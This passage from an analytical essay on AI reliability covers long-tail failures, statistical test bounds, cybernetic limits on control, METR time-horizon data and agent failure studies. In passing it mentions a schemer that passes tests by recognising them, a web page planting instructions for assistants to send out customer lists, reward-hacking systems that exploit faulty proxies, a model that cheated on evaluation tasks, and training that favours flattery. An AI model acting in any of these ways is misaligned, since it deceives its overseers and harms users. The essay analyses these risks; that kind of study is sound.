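| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
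| 1 in 10 million | 200,000 | 2% |

The developer can remove a quarter of all failures with ten repairs. The next quarter takes 1,000 repairs, and the remaining half takes 200,000. A company that sends 1,000 requests a day would see any particular failure from the last row about once in 27 years, but it would see 20 failures from that row every day, almost all of them new. If the last row had 2,000 kinds of failure instead of 200,000, they would affect only 0.02 percent of requests, and the developer could ignore them.

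*What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes an insurer that studies every large fire and finds a way to prevent that kind of fire in future. After a few decades it has stopped 95 percent of fires, but the rare disasters that could bankrupt it are as likely as ever, and it now gets fewer warnings. The essay then turns to self-driving cars. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, there are 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. (This counts the same six subsystems many times over. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still far too many to repair singly.)

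A reader replied that such failures are "just numerous", which doesn't make them likely. When a fairly safe car goes wrong, the reader argued, the cause is usually something simple, such as software that mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The essay supposes that 30 percent of the remaining problems might need half a dozen subsystems, but very few failures in the software records were that complicated, which supports the reader's view. However, a developer who has already fixed the simple problems will have a larger share of complicated ones left. A long tail also requires only that there be many unrelated failures, and each of them can be simple.

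Whether repairs can keep up depends on how many failures share a cause. If 50,000 of the rare failures in the table come from one weak skill, such as reading handwriting, a single improvement could remove them all. Another reader of *What's Hard About Long Tails?* expected a system that generalizes well to handle rare cases it had never seen. But if each failure has a separate cause, each repair removes only one of the 200,000 failures.

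### Three thousand clean trials

A company can also skip the counting and test the assistant. Suppose it fails a fraction p of the time and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the company can put an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or roughly 4,750 with one failure.

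The number of tasks the assistant can do doesn't appear in this formula. If the company draws 3,000 requests at random from its everyday work and all of them succeed, it can bound the average failure rate at 1 in 1,000, however many behaviors the assistant has. But a behavior that people rarely ask for could fail every time without raising the average much.

A company that wants the same bound for every behavior has to test each one, and the total amount of testing depends on how far evidence about one behavior also applies to others.

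| How far evidence carries over | Trials for 10 behaviors | Trials for 100 behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| To all behaviors | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Within families of ten | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Not at all | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Not at all, and each pair needs its own test | 135,000 | 14,850,000 |

If a person needs one minute to check each result, 300,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. These totals assume that the tests find no failures. If each of the 100 behaviors failed once in 10,000 attempts, a tenth of the rate the company allows, the tests would still find about 30 failures, spread over about 26 behaviors, and the company would have to test all of those behaviors for longer.

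Combinatorial tests don't remove this burden. They work well for ordinary programs partly because a program that handles a combination correctly once will usually do so again. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the company learns much less from a single success.

After each update to the assistant, old evidence may not apply to the new version. Diana Spears, a computer scientist who worked on the safety of learning agents, described a favorable case in an interview with Muehlhauser of MIRI. Her agents, such as rovers on Mars, follow a plan made of explicit states and actions, and a computer proves that the plan obeys a safety rule. If a rover later learns to drive to location 6 instead of location 4, the computer rechecks only the changed part of the plan and whatever depends on it. In her experiments, this was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking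 the whole plan. For some kinds of learning, she could prove in advance that the rule would still hold, so no recheck was needed.

This works because anyone can see which parts of such a plan depend on which. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many behaviors, so a narrow change can have wider effects, as it did in the model that learned to write insecure code and then misbehaved elsewhere. A cautious company would therefore retest behaviors that the developer did not intend to change.

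The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A schemer that could recognize a test would pass all 3,000 trials, and running millions more wouldn't expose it.

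## How sensing and actuation shift the balance

A system can recognize a test only if it can observe something that sets the test apart from real work, such as a supplier with an implausible name. The ability to notice such details also helps an honest office assistant spot a forged invoice. Sensing lets a system notice mistakes, but it also exposes it to false and hostile content. Someone could publish a web page with instructions for AI assistants to forward their customer lists to a certain address, and an assistant that can't tell its employer's instructions from other text might obey.

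Actuation has similarly mixed effects. An assistant that can edit files can overwrite the wrong one, but it can also restore the old version. Two mathematical results about control help show when extra sensing or actuation raises or lowers the error ratio.

### Sixteen time zones

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes control as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator's goal is to keep it the same every time.

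Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how well the regulator can do. If the table has r rows and c columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column, at least r/c different outcomes will remain. This is because each outcome appears at most c times in the whole table, so it can cover at most c of the r rows.

Suppose the assistant books calls with customers who are 0 to 15 hours ahead of the office, but the calendar software can shift a call only by 0, 4, 8 or 12 hours. There are 16 disturbances and four responses, so at least four kinds of outcome remain. At best, some calls are on time and others are one, two or three hours off.

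If the company then takes on customers in half-hour time zones, there are 32 disturbances. With the same four shifts, eight kinds of outcome remain, from no error to three and a half hours. If the software gets eight shifts instead of four, two hours apart, the number of kinds of outcome drops back to four.

At most c of the r time zones get a punctual call. If only punctual calls count as successes and all the time zones are equally common, the error ratio is therefore at least r/c − 1. This minimum starts at 3, rises to 7 when the number of disturbances (r) doubles, and returns to 3 when the number of responses (c) doubles too.

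A new tool can therefore raise or lower the ratio. It adds columns to the table, because the assistant can do more, but it usually adds rows too, because the assistant meets new situations. When the assistant starts paying invoices, it gains a few responses, such as paying, holding and querying, but it also has to deal with duplicate invoices, closed accounts, changed bank details and forgeries.

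### When the law applies

Ashby stresses that the law does not depend on experiment. It follows from how entries can fit into a table, so no new invention can break it. A real problem may not resemble such a table, however.

One assumption is that under any fixed response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(k × c). With k = 4, the regulator might bring all 16 disturbances to the same outcome with only four responses. Ashby's example of this kind of protection is a tortoise's shell, which keeps many different blows and bites from having much effect. He contrasts it with a fencer, who wears no armor and has to parry each attack. The assistant could get similar protection by sending emails instead of booking calls, because an email can wait until the customer wakes up.

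Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* criticizes a popular version of the law, in which a controller must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. A general AI system likewise doesn't need a separate response to everything that could happen to it.

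The law also assumes that the regulator gets information about the disturbance in time to respond. A thermostat gets none until the temperature has begun to change. Ashby shows that such a regulator can't be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it receives about the disturbance. It can still be very useful if small errors come before large ones, since it can respond to the small ones. An assistant that learns from complaints could correct its tone this way after a few curt messages, but complaints would come too late to prevent its first payment to a fraudster.

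Finally, the law describes the number of kinds of outcome, not how bad they are. If customers don't mind a call that is up to three hours late, all four kinds of outcome in the first example are successes.

Ashby also discusses why higher animals have sensitive skins and an instinct to explore, which expose them to more variety than they immediately need. Some of that variety threatens them, but some is information that helps them block other threats. Extra sensing is worthwhile if the animal can use the information. The assistant's inbox receives both forged invoices and the bank's fraud warnings, and blocking all mail would keep out both.

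### One bit for one bit

Sensing is only implicit in Ashby's game, because the regulator always sees the row. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) calculates how much sensing can improve control.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible state x. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among 16 equally likely possibilities has four. Their main result is

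ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side of the inequality is the reduction in uncertainty that a controller achieves when it senses the system before acting. ΔH_open is the largest reduction it could achieve without sensing. I(X;C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller's state carries about the system's state. Each bit of sensing can therefore reduce the uncertainty of the outcome by at most one extra bit.

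The reason is that a controller that has taken a reading is in the same position as a blind controller that started with less uncertainty. The reading removes I(X;C) bits on average, and a blind action can remove at most ΔH_open more. (In Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, ΔH_open is the maximum over every possible starting distribution, because a reading can leave the controller with any of them.)

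Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the light, neither choice changes those odds. If it can see the light, it can use that one bit of information to make sure the light ends up off, which removes one bit of uncertainty about the light's state.

If the sensor gives the wrong reading 10 percent of the time, it supplies about 0.53 bits. The light then ends up on 10 percent of the time, because every wrong reading leaves it on.

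If the sensor is always wrong, the light always ends up on. No uncertainty remains, so the controller counts as perfectly efficient even though it fails every time. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than limiting entropy. This matters for hostile content because a fraudster who controls what the assistant reads about a supplier's bank account can make a wrong outcome entirely predictable.

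### More reach without more sensing

If a system's reach grows but its sensing doesn't, the minimum uncertainty set by the bound can rise. Sixteen equally likely situations have four bits of entropy. If the assistant's sensing supplies two bits and acting without sensing can't reduce the entropy, at least two bits of uncertainty remain. If a new tool doubles the number of situations, the entropy rises to five bits and at least three remain. One more bit of sensing could bring the remaining uncertainty back to two bits.

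Getting from bits of uncertainty to the error ratio requires a stricter assumption, because bits don't count failures. Suppose each situation has exactly one right response, and each response is right for exactly one situation. An assistant that can distinguish only four readings can use at most four responses sensibly, however many it has. In general, an assistant can handle at most as many situations as it has distinguishable readings or available responses, whichever is fewer.

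| Equally common situations | Responses | Readings it can tell apart | Situations handled, at most | Error ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 32 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

In the third row, the assistant has twice as many responses as before but no better information about when to use them, so the minimum error ratio stays at 7. Extending the assistant's reach raises that minimum when it adds new situations without new ways to tell them apart.

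More precise movement doesn't help either if the sensor is coarse. In one of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller moves an object towards a target after a sensor shows which grid cell the object is in. If the object could start anywhere in a 16-centimeter range and each cell is four centimeters wide, it ends up somewhere in a four-centimeter range around the target, even with a more precise motor.

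These are minimums, and a system with spare sensing may far exceed them. An assistant that can open every file in the company receives far more than two bits. But I(X;C) includes only information that reaches the controller, so an invoice that the assistant opens and misreads contributes little. For such a system, reading files more accurately could matter more than having access to more of them.

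The bound also treats each act of control separately. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates it for a single action after a single observation. But an agent that works for hours observes and acts many times, so it can sometimes make up for a poor first observation by looking again.

### Actions that work without looking

Some actions reduce uncertainty without any sensing, which gives a precise meaning to the idea that actuation can correct mistakes. Touchette and Lloyd distinguish actions by what they do to the possible states of a system:

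- A one-to-one action takes each state to a different state and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Flipping a switch is an example, and so is swapping two suppliers' payments.
- A many-to-one action takes several states to the same state and reduces the uncertainty. Restoring last night's backup does this, because the files end up the same whatever the assistant did to them during the day.
- A one-to-many action can lead to several states and may increase the uncertainty. A payment tool that sometimes loses its connection halfway leaves the company unsure whether the supplier has the money.

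A company that wants to give its assistant more reach without more sensing should therefore prefer tools of the second kind. They raise ΔH_open, which lets the controller remove more uncertainty without observing the system. But restoring a backup also erases the day's good work. Somebody still needs information to judge whether the damage is bad enough to justify that loss, and whether it's damage a backup can undo, since restoring the company's files doesn't recall an email that was already sent.

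### More power to pursue the wrong goal

Neither result covers a controller that aims at the wrong outcome. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when such a controller gets better equipment. They trained each system on a proxy objective using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They then scored it on a second measure that represented what people wanted.

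There were four simulated environments:

- In the traffic environment, the system controls the acceleration of a few cars among many that behave like human drivers.
- In the COVID environment, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules in a population modeled on Austin, Texas.
- In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on readings every five minutes.
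- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

Pan and colleagues designed nine faulty proxies for these environments. Some weighted the right considerations incorrectly, some measured the wrong thing, and some measured the right thing in only part of the area. For instance, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

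The main experiment varied the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, performance on the true measure dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain size. Three further experiments varied other resources in one environment each.

| What improved | Environment | Proxy score | True score |
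|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Quality of observations | COVID | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

Pan and colleagues varied the precision of actions by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then making the step smaller. They improved the system's observations by randomly testing a larger share of the population, which gave it a better picture of the epidemic.

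Surprisingly, better sensing made the result slightly worse in the last row. The proxy covered infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political cost. Better information may have helped the system exploit that omission, although its proxy score did not clearly improve. This small effect in one environment shows that better sensing can hurt, but not that it usually does.

One of the sudden drops happened in traffic, where the designers had replaced the goal of short commutes with high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this failure.

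In the COVID environment, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both the number of intensive care patients and the average severity of restrictions low. Acting early could also provoke unrest, because people would face strict rules before they saw many signs of illness. In the glucose environment, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, which is a failure only for a patient who cares more about cost than risk.

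Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skillfully, survived longer and earned more points, so the proxy and the true measure rose together. (Some networks did find a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running.)

A proxy that looks reliable can still fail. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and true scores had a strong positive correlation, even in some where larger networks did worse. They also tried to detect bad systems by comparing each system's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. This was only partly successful, as every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

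These experiments measure average scores and don't count failures, so they can't give us a growth exponent. The systems were also small networks in simulators. The experiments do show that sensing and actuation can't safely compensate for a bad goal, since a system may use both to pursue that goal. This fits the earlier theorem about goals that leave something out.

A more recent theoretical paper, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), applies Goodhart's law to systems that learn from human preferences. It splits the learned reward r into two parts:

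r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an output really is, s is an irrelevant feature that people's ratings happen to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and the assistant can write two letters. The plain letter scores 0.9 for acceptability and 0.2 for flattery, so its reward is 0.55. The flattering letter scores 0.6 for acceptability and 0.8 for flattery, so its reward is 0.7, and training favors it. An assistant that couldn't write flattering letters would have sent the plain one, which is more acceptable.

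### What developers report

If actuation causes so many problems, we might expect it to account for most recorded real failures. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted two collections of failures by the ability involved. One has 1,196 failures from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss problems with it, and the other has 397 from research papers.

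Actuation accounts for 783 of the GitHub failures (65.5 percent) and 69 of those from papers (17.4 percent). Reasoning accounts for a smaller share on GitHub (10.8 percent) than in papers (27.7 percent). Misinterpreted perceptions, the type closest to a failure of sensing, make up 1 percent on GitHub and 8.6 percent in papers.

These shares don't show that actuation is the least reliable part of an agent, because the collections, like Yampolskiy's list of AI failures, don't record how many attempts succeeded. In a group of 100 failures with the GitHub proportions, about 65 would involve actuation and 11 reasoning. If the agents had made 13,000 tool calls and 550 plans, 0.5 percent of the tool calls and 2 percent of the plans would have failed. Reasoning would then have failed four times as often per attempt, despite causing far fewer of the failures.

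The records also depend on what people notice and choose to report. A failed tool call usually produces an error message, while a poor plan may produce a plausible result that nobody questions. Li and colleagues found the GitHub records by searching for words such as "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which probably turn up more failed actions than bad judgments. Papers are biased too, since researchers tend to study the failures that interest them.

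A few unusual projects do not explain the difference between the two collections. The records came from 229 projects, and the largest contributed 8.9 percent of them. When Li and colleagues allowed for failures that came from the same project or paper, the gap of 48 percentage points had a 95 percent confidence interval of about 41 to 56 points. They still warn that the shares do not estimate how common each failure is in practice.

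Many of the actuation failures also had causes outside the agent. Li and colleagues looked more closely at 771 GitHub failures that involved actuation while an agent was carrying out its plan. External conditions, such as a service that was down or had changed its interface, were mainly responsible for 61 percent, and the agent was mainly responsible for the other 39 percent. Users see both as errors, but they need different repairs. An agent that invents an account number needs better checks, but when a bank's service is down, the bank has to fix it.

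One category covers failures of monitoring and correction, such as when an agent keeps repeating a failed action and ignores the error message. These make up about 12 percent of failures in each collection. Because the means of correction can also fail, adding more of them won't necessarily reduce failures.

### Can correction keep up?

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry, argues that correction will eventually fall behind if AI becomes fully autonomous. By this he means machinery that learns, maintains itself and replaces its own parts without any need for people. The argument goes roughly as follows:

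1. The parts of such a system affect their surroundings in many ways, most of which nobody plans or tracks.
2. Effects that help the parts survive and multiply become more common over time, much as useful traits do in evolution.
3. Machines thrive in conditions that people can't survive. Making computer chips, for example, requires extreme heat and toxic chemicals.
4. To keep the planet habitable, a control system would have to detect and correct every dangerous trend in time.
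5. No control system can do this indefinitely, because its model of the world is always simpler than the world, and the possible interactions multiply as the machinery grows.

Ellen and Landry conclude that no such system could stay safe in the long term, even if its original goals were good.

One critic replied that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent system could use extra resources for backups, so that small errors cancel out. The response was that backups work well in aircraft, where the software doesn't constantly rewrite itself. Even there, control is imperfect. A Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight after two earlier crashes had led to closer oversight.

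The Boeing example shows that controls sometimes fail, which few people would dispute. To support the argument, it would also have to show that controls fall further behind as systems become more complex.

Another critic accepted that the danger was plausible but denied that it was logically inevitable. Machines might leave Earth or live alongside biological life, and developers could design them to resist the pressures that Ellen describes. The critic pointed out that most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for many generations, even though the meat would be useful. A superhuman system might be so good at restraint that nobody should expect a failure even over geological time. (A third person suggested that the custom has an economic benefit, since a poor family can let its cow graze on other people's land. That would make it a weaker example of restraint.)

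Ellen replied that human examples don't carry over to self-sufficient machinery. Even if most of the machines left Earth, the few that stayed could make it uninhabitable. He added that even if safety were impossible only in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

The results about control are consistent with both sides. A regulator doesn't have to cancel every effect, only those that push something vital out of its acceptable range. Human survival depends on conditions such as temperature and oxygen, which instruments can measure without tracking every machine that affects them. If enough different effects leave these conditions unchanged, the fifth step doesn't follow from the number of possible interactions.

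To control a chaotic system, in which small differences grow quickly, a controller must also be fast enough and never stop. In Touchette and Lloyd's analysis, if uncertainty about the system doubles at every step, the controller needs at least one bit of new information per step to keep up. In a simulation, they held such a system near its target from step 50 to step 150 with small adjustments, and the instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

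Ellen's argument is strongest over the long term. If the chance of a fatal failure were a constant 0.1 percent a year, the total chance would reach about 63 percent over 1,000 years. But if the yearly chance halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18 percent. Ellen and Landry would need to show that the yearly chance can't keep falling, not just that it is never zero.

### Equipping the office assistant

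A company choosing tools can compare how each would change its ratio of errors to successes, E/S. Suppose a tool adds ΔS successes and ΔE errors, counting any effects on existing work. If ΔS is positive, the ratio falls when ΔE/ΔS is lower than E/S and rises when it is higher.

The table applies this to an assistant that handles 1,000 requests a month and fails at 50 of them. The figures are hypothetical, and each addition starts from the same assistant.

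| Addition | Successes | Errors | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 0.053 |
| Checks the approved supplier list before paying | 958 | 42 | 0.044 |
| Can undo file changes when an employee asks | 950 | 50 | 0.053 |
| Compares each edited file with the old version and undoes mistakes | 955 | 45 | 0.047 |
| Makes 100 instant bank transfers | 1,042 | 58 | 0.056 |
| Makes 100 instant bank transfers after confirming each recipient | 1,048 | 52 | 0.050 |
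| Answers 100 questions using the open web | 1,040 | 60 | 0.058 |

The supplier list is the best addition here because it gives the assistant a new way to tell situations apart without creating new situations, and because it comes from a source that outsiders can't easily change. However, an outdated entry might block a correct payment. In the table, the list prevents ten errors and causes two.

An undo function alone reduces the harm but doesn't change the ratio of failures to successes, because the assistant has already made the mistake by the time an employee complains. If the assistant compares the files and restores the old version before finishing the task, the mistake never becomes a failure. The undo function is an actuator, and it improves the ratio only when the assistant also has a sensor that detects the mistake.

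Whether instant transfers improve or worsen the ratio depends on the sensing that comes with them. If the assistant makes the transfers without new checks, 8 of the 100 go wrong and the ratio worsens. If it first confirms the recipient's name with the bank, only 2 go wrong and the ratio improves.

Web access worsens the ratio because false or hostile pages spoil six requests that the assistant would otherwise have handled correctly. It also fails four of the 100 new questions, though that is a lower rate than for its existing work. The company could prevent much of this by having a separate assistant, with no access to files or payments, read the web and pass on only short factual answers. A false answer could still mislead the main assistant, but a hostile page could not directly trigger a payment.

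## What measured error rates show

A published error rate is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it covers a fixed set of tasks or whatever tasks people choose to hand over. For example, an office assistant that failed 5 percent of its requests both last year and this year may not have improved, or it may have improved a great deal while its employer gave it harder work.

### Half-lives

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts success half the time. The horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

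Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If h is the horizon and t is the length of the task, the success rate is

0.5^(t/h)

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The table gives the failure rates.

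| | 1-hour horizon | 4-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour task | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| 4-hour task | 94% | 50% | 16% |
| 16-hour task | 99.998% | 94% | 50% |

A company that keeps giving its agent one-hour tasks sees the failure rate drop from 50 percent to 4 percent as the horizon grows from one hour to sixteen. Successes rise while errors fall, so the growth exponent is negative. If the company switches to sixteen-hour tasks as soon as the horizon reaches sixteen hours, half of them fail and the error ratio returns to 1. The failure rate falls when users lengthen their tasks more slowly than the horizon grows, and rises when they lengthen them faster.

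Failures become rarer as the horizon grows if we count them per hour of work instead of per task. A system with a one-hour horizon fails about eight of sixteen one-hour tasks. A system with a sixteen-hour horizon can do the same amount of work in a single sixteen-hour task, which it fails about half the time. That is a sixteenth as many failures on average, but each one can spoil sixteen hours of work instead of one.

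### 93 minutes or 27

METR also estimates an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five. Under a constant hazard rate, this should be 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon, because 0.5^0.322 is 0.8. Ord checked this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, gives METR's figures for two later models. There are also figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's original set of tasks.

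| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord considered the first result close enough, given the noise in the data. Noise can't easily explain the last result, where the prediction is more than three times too high. In the table, the 50 percent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 percent horizon less than doubled.

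METR's own curve has a second parameter, β, that allows for this. Under that curve, the error ratio takes a very simple form:

E/S = (t/h)^β

A smaller β means that an agent's failure rate falls less as tasks get shorter. Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of the horizon cuts the error ratio on a given task by a third. An agent with the same β and a sixteen-hour horizon would still fail a one-hour task about 16.5 percent of the time, four times the rate that Ord's model gives. Failure rates on fixed tasks fall as the horizon grows under both Ord's model and METR's curve, but much more slowly under METR's.

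The difference is large for anyone who needs high reliability. An employer who wants an agent with a sixteen-hour horizon to succeed 99 percent of the time could give it tasks of up to 14 minutes on Ord's model, but only 22 seconds on the flatter curve. Both figures are extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues chose 50 percent as their main threshold because it is the easiest to estimate, and success rates near 99 percent are far harder to measure.

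### Long tasks or hard ones?

One explanation for the flatter curves is that an agent that gets through the first hour may have understood the task, so it is less likely to fail in the second. Ord later came to accept a declining hazard rate.

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and ten minutes on the other half. It completes about 47 percent of one-hour tasks and 44 percent of two-hour tasks. The success rate falls only slightly between one and two hours because the agent fails nearly all the difficult tasks within the first hour, even though the hazard rate is constant on every task.

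(People show a slow decline too. In METR's data they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and still more than 20 percent of those that took twelve hours. A constant hazard rate would give 0.4 percent at twelve hours. Ord's text gives 6.25 percent, which comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it. Either way people did better, though the data mix people of different abilities.)

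In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the curves alone can't distinguish these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs. If the hazard rate is constant and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, an agent completes a 30-minute task twice in a row exactly as often as it completes a 60-minute task once. Requiring four successes in a row should therefore shrink the 50 percent horizon by a factor of 4. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

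An agent that succeeds once at a task is more likely to succeed again than a constant hazard rate would suggest. Zhao cites a count in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. For the five frontier models in METR's original release, Zhao's estimates point away from a declining hazard rate, so agents may not become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But the estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't verify, and the result for METR's newer tasks changes with how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao leaves open whether the hazard rate really rises during a task or whether human completion time is just a loose measure of difficulty.

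Independent evidence suggests that the time a task takes humans is only loosely related to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

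It is fairly useful to a company if repeated runs of its agent on the same task all succeed or all fail, because the company can then learn which tasks the agent fails and give those to employees. This lowers its error ratio without any improvement in the agent. Retrying failed tasks will help less than it would if the failures were random.

### Running out of tasks

METR's latest time horizon estimates are too uncertain to support fine comparisons. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can't do in order to find the model's limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

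With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends mostly on what counts as a failure, because the model cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) obtained three estimates:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- 71 hours if the cheating attempts are left out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That fits the definition of an error case, since a user who asks for working software doesn't want a program that passes the test by cheating. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

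Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November 2026, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check and did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

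The older tasks were also easier in other ways than real work such as paying an invoice. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks have penalties for mistakes.

### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

Success rates are lower on real work, but they are improving there too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own.

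| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Error ratio in March | Error ratio in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 6.7 | 1.9 |

Agents failed 77 percent of the shorter tasks in March, but only 65 percent of tasks twice as long in October. In this case, users could move on to longer tasks without a higher failure rate.

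OpenAI's researchers may well have seen more failures in total. Suppose they gave agents 1,000 of the shorter tasks in March and 3,000 in October. Failures would rise from 770 to 1,620 and successes from 230 to 1,380, giving a growth exponent of about 0.42.

These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the tasks in October differed from those in March. Researchers may have learned which work suits an agent, which would explain some of the improvement. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they completed 69 percent of communication tasks and 43 percent of those that involved building research infrastructure. With differences this large, a company's failure rate could double just because its mix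 of tasks changed.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmarks flatter AI systems. By his calculation, agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's horizons are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from the way people measure human time, since an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as the skilled programmers METR uses for comparison. A tenfold correction would still leave the benchmark figures three or four times too high. (Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, so the 16 minutes includes a guess.)

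### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

Success rates don't show whether a system makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases by splitting error into bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the office assistant gets the same request four times and should book the meeting for the 10th each time. Error is the average squared distance from the right date. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right date, and variance is the spread around the average answer.

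| Dates it chooses | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

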